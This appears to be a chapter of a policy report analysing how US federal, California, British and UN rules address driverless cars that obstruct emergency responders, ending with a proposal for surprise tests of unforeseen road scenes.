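The order covers crashes only, so NHTSA still has to hear about a blocked fire engine from the fire department or the news.

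### The letter of 8 July 2026

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems that the agency had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

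Morrison named no company and gave no dates or places. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* supplies some of the missing detail from a TechCrunch investigation, which found at least six emergencies up to March in which police or other responders had to take control of a Waymo, including one in which an officer was responding to a mass shooting. In June, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. The letter came four days after the San Francisco fireworks and seven months after the power cut in which stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance.

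Nobody has published how many emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble, or how often human drivers get in the way, so we can't calculate a rate from these incidents. They show only that the problem occurred in several kinds of emergency.

Morrison wrote in the letter that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. TNW's headline presented this as a demand for a fix by then. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter is not a binding rule and sets no performance standard. Morrison reminded developers that human drivers who obstruct an emergency crew face fines and even jail, but he didn't specify a penalty for a company.

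Waymo declined to comment to Axios. In Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, the trial lawyer Amy Witherite complains that the company calls every failure an isolated incident. Lawyers who sue over crashes have an interest in saying so, but NHTSA had also described a pattern. A week after the letter, the agency had not opened an investigation into the interference, as it often does with similar concerns. Its next public step was to include emergency crews among the subjects of new guidance. Regulators took formal action over other failures in November, with a federal query about school buses and a California order about freeways.

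### What the label changes

Morrison called the failures a "functional insufficiency" and added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". But a failure can be both a functional insufficiency and an edge case. Waymo recalled its software over a pickup towed at an angle through Phoenix, even though that scene was extremely rare.

Responsibility depends more on whether Morrison was right that emergency scenes are common. If they were rare, a company could argue that it was reasonable to focus on other problems. But if they are an ordinary part of city driving, a company that deploys cars unable to handle them has chosen to take that risk.

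He seems to be right, because ambulances and fire engines are out every day in any large city. A careful driver who sees flares and cones slows down and keeps clear without knowing what has happened. Developers know all of these signs, and the signs are common to many emergencies, even if a developer could object that no two emergencies look alike and that few engineers would think of a gas explosion at an apartment building. Most of these scenes are therefore known but unhandled cases by the definitions used for the earlier failures.

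The label "functional insufficiency" comes from ISO 21448 and has limited legal force. An American recall depends on whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and Morrison didn't say he had found such a defect. Still, developers can no longer plausibly claim they didn't expect trouble at emergency scenes, which will probably matter the next time NHTSA or a court judges one of these failures.

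### The federal package of 30 July

Three weeks after the letter, NHTSA announced five measures, most of them meant to help the industry grow. Two make it easier for companies to apply for exemptions from federal vehicle standards. The other three relate more directly to unusual scenes.

An exemption for Zoox covers its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals and so can't meet standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* puts the exemption's limit at 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* adds that Zoox must keep reporting data.

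NHTSA used to attach one fixed set of conditions to an exemption, if it attached any. It now makes exempted vehicles subject to a separate "operational authorization", which it can change later. A company might start with a few slow vehicles in one district and get permission for more as the system improves. NHTSA can also change the terms when a safety problem appears, which suits unforeseen cases well because nobody has to predict the problem in advance. But the authorization applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards however its software behaves, so it doesn't need one.

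NHTSA also plans to issue new technical guidance, its first since 2017. It will cover emergency crews, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and safety management systems, which are a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. Companies won't have to follow the guidance, but according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it will probably indicate what the agency considers an unreasonable risk, which could influence its investigations.

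The most ambitious measure is a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International, which will gather data for the first federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA had begun work on the standard in March. By law, such a standard must be practicable and state its requirements in objective terms, and manufacturers must be able to verify in advance that a vehicle will pass. These conditions work well for braking distances but are much harder to apply to the handling of unforeseen situations, and they tend to lead the agency back to a list of known scenarios.

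The campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety said the consortium should not replace binding rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The group's worry is reasonable, since three years of data-gathering will impose no requirements until NHTSA turns the results into a regulation.

### Bills in Congress

In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill to turn Morrison's appeal into law. As Fischer describes it, companies would have to run a 24-hour emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds. They would also have to comply within two minutes when officials ask them to keep their cars out of an area for up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles support emergency crews, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

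The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a broader bill, would stop states and cities from banning automated passenger vehicles. A House committee left the bill out of its large transport package but included rules for driverless trucks, which would require manufacturers to present their own safety case. In the summer, the Eno Center for Transportation thought Congress was unlikely to pass a law on passenger vehicles in the current session.

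### California's 2026 rules

California already requires much of what Mullin proposes. The state's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and the main duties towards emergency crews began on 1 July. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets them out:

- **Emergency calls.** The company must have a dedicated line with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds, and a voice link in the vehicle that reaches a person just as fast. The staff must know the vehicle's situation. They must be able to immobilise it, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
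- **Electronic geofencing.** When an emergency official sends a message that marks off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.
- **Notices of noncompliance.** A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.
- **Permit restrictions.** The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types, hours or weather conditions, or require a person on board, without suspending the whole permit.

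The rule on calls addresses a real problem, as the long wait on Waymo's hotline during the power cut showed. But it limits only the wait for an answer, and the rules set no deadline for moving the car out of the way.

Geofencing is the most useful of these powers in unforeseen cases because an official can give an address or street corner without explaining the emergency, and the car can avoid the area without interpreting what is happening there. But the official must first learn of the emergency, and the company then has two minutes to comply. A car at 25 mph travels more than three-quarters of a mile in that time, so the first cars to reach a scene will often arrive before a geofence is in place.

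The rule also only requires the company to *direct* cars already inside the zone to leave, which may be all it can do when a crowd has blocked the street. California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the duty more broadly, stating that any such car must leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department narrowed the rule's wording to match the underlying state law, after commenters objected that the draft went beyond that law.

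The section that creates the notices sets no fine, although news reports such as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) described them as citations. The notices are useful because they build a record. After a notice, the DMV can request video and sensor data, and a series of similar notices could justify a restriction.

The California DMV can impose a restriction at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating until an investigation is finished. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force while it waits. To get the restriction lifted, it must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV used the same words in November when it took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. It could act before learning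 why the cars kept entering closed lanes because it had found that waiting was too dangerous.

#### Before the permit

California also requires a robotaxi company to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and then another 50,000 without one, before it can start service. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that the car fails less than about once in 17,000 miles. The requirement can screen out very unreliable systems, but it provides almost no evidence about how a car handles rare scenes.

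The company must also describe its safety case, the same kind of structured argument that UL 4600 calls for. The description "may include" how testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios", so discussing unforeseen cases is optional. The DMV says that no overarching safety standard exists for these systems, so it lets each company choose and explain its methods. It asks for a description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself, which may be highly technical and voluminous, but it can request more information and consult outside experts.

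Two changes to the reporting rules should make unusual failures easier to see. Companies used to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, but the DMV found that it learned little about safety from these figures. It now asks about system failures that affect the driving. Robotaxi companies must also report immobilised vehicles every quarter, which covers the stalled cars that federal crash reports leave out.

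### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain starts with the level of safety it wants. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the human average used in the crash comparisons. It also applies to situations nobody has listed, because one can always ask what a careful and competent driver would have done. Such a driver would have stopped at the flooded road in San Antonio. The right response to a pogo stick in the fast lane is less obvious, but a jury could probably agree on one.

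To qualify as self-driving under the Act, a vehicle must drive to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

The law also sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which must keep the vehicle up to standard for as long as the authorisation lasts. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If nobody is in that seat, a licensed operator takes on duties for the journey. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays an injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the software.

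American law has no equally clear national answer. Morrison noted that human drivers go to jail for blocking an ambulance, but could not say who would go to jail when the driver is a program. But most of the British system still depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. American regulators have already dealt with problems from large fleets that the British regulator has not yet faced.

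### The UN regulation, Europe and China

The global regulation that the United Nations adopted on 24 June 2026 sets an outcome standard and requires proof of a safety process. The draft that NHTSA sought comments on covered driving, interactions with users, the manufacturer's safety management system, its test methods, a safety case and monitoring after release. Monitoring matters most for unforeseen situations because it requires the manufacturer to keep looking for gaps in the safety case after an authority has accepted it.

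Europe, China, Japan and the United States all voted in favour. NHTSA says manufacturers will be able to expand across borders without rebuilding their safety framework for every country. That may be optimistic, because the text has to fit into very different legal systems. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, so an official can read the safety case and refuse approval. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The vote didn't by itself create an American standard, and a safety case is a matter of judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the American demand for objective tests.

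### State rules and delay

Companies and the federal government complain about a "patchwork" of state rules, which NHTSA claims has stifled innovation for years. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, but he also wanted to make safety management systems compulsory.

The complaint that rules differ between states is stronger for some rules than for others. A company that answers emergency calls within 30 seconds in California will satisfy any state that allows a minute, and cars already have to follow different traffic laws in different states. Separate forms, permits and data formats cost money without making anyone safer. Bans and caps are a bigger obstacle, because no engineering can satisfy them. In Washington, D.C., where cars may not operate without a driver, the industry supported a bill to allow robotaxis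 but worried about its fleet-size limits and per-mile tax.

Companies can also get burdensome rules changed, as they did in California. The DMV dropped a plan to make truck operators list every route and local road, and it rewrote its definition of a remote assistant to match the industry's. Its rules opened the state to heavy driverless trucks, which pleased Aurora. The Teamsters union has sued the department, alleging that it failed to study the economic costs and the harm to people.

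Delay is also a fair concern, because if robotaxis do cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, more people are injured each month a city waits for them. But Charles Allen, who wrote the D.C. bill, sees an advantage in being a "second mover" that learns from other cities. For example, San Francisco learned from bad experience that it needed emergency geofencing, and the next city can have it from the first day.

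### Testing scenes that nobody has listed

None of these rules directly tests how a car behaves in an unusual situation. An opinion article in Streetsblog proposes that the coming federal standard include such a test. Manufacturers would identify the conditions in which ordinary driving rules don't work, demonstrate a safe default for each, and show what happens when the car's confidence drops. Police officers and others with authority would have a reliable way to intervene. Remote helpers would have defined powers, and regulators would know how the company logs the use of those powers.

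This would be worth doing, if only because so many failures have involved hand signals, closed lanes and other things that any manufacturer would list. But the list would still leave out situations the manufacturer hadn't thought of.

There is also no single safe default, as the US 101 and Cruise crashes showed, so examiners would instead have to judge the result, such as whether the car hit anything, left room for a fire engine, or obeyed the officer.

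A regulator could publish the pass marks but keep the test scenes secret, much as candidates in an ordinary driving test know what the examiner will look for but not what will happen on the road. It could put the scenes together shortly before the test from parts such as a fire hose across the road, a broken-down bus and an officer pointing the wrong way. Each scene could be used only once, because the company would afterwards train its software on it and update every car.

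A car that handles 20 surprises without a mistake could still fail on up to about 14% of future surprises, at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 different scenes with no failures. That is too many to build on a track, but a real car could be tested with virtual objects, as in the Michigan tests. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes its research on this kind of augmented reality and on objective ways to choose scenarios.

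The test would also need plenty of ordinary scenes. Otherwise a company could pass by making its car stop for anything unusual, which would leave more robotaxis stalled in the city.

Companies shouldn't choose the test scenes, and a consortium that includes them would have trouble keeping the scenes secret. An independent laboratory could choose them, using other fleets' incident files and ideas from firefighters, police officers and disabled people. People who work on the street every day would probably think of situations that engineers and officials wouldn't. They would still miss some, so the closest an examiner can get to the pogo stick problem is to test how well a car copes with scenes that are new to the car, though not to the examiner.

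It is doubtful that federal law would allow a surprise test, because manufacturers must be able to verify in advance that they will pass. NHTSA might address this by publishing all the test elements and combining them at random, but then manufacturers would know every element. California has more freedom. It grants permits based on its own judgement of whether a vehicle is safe enough and can already consult outside experts, so it could add a surprise test to that review. If Congress overrode the states' permit systems, that option would disappear unless the federal government offered its own surprise test.
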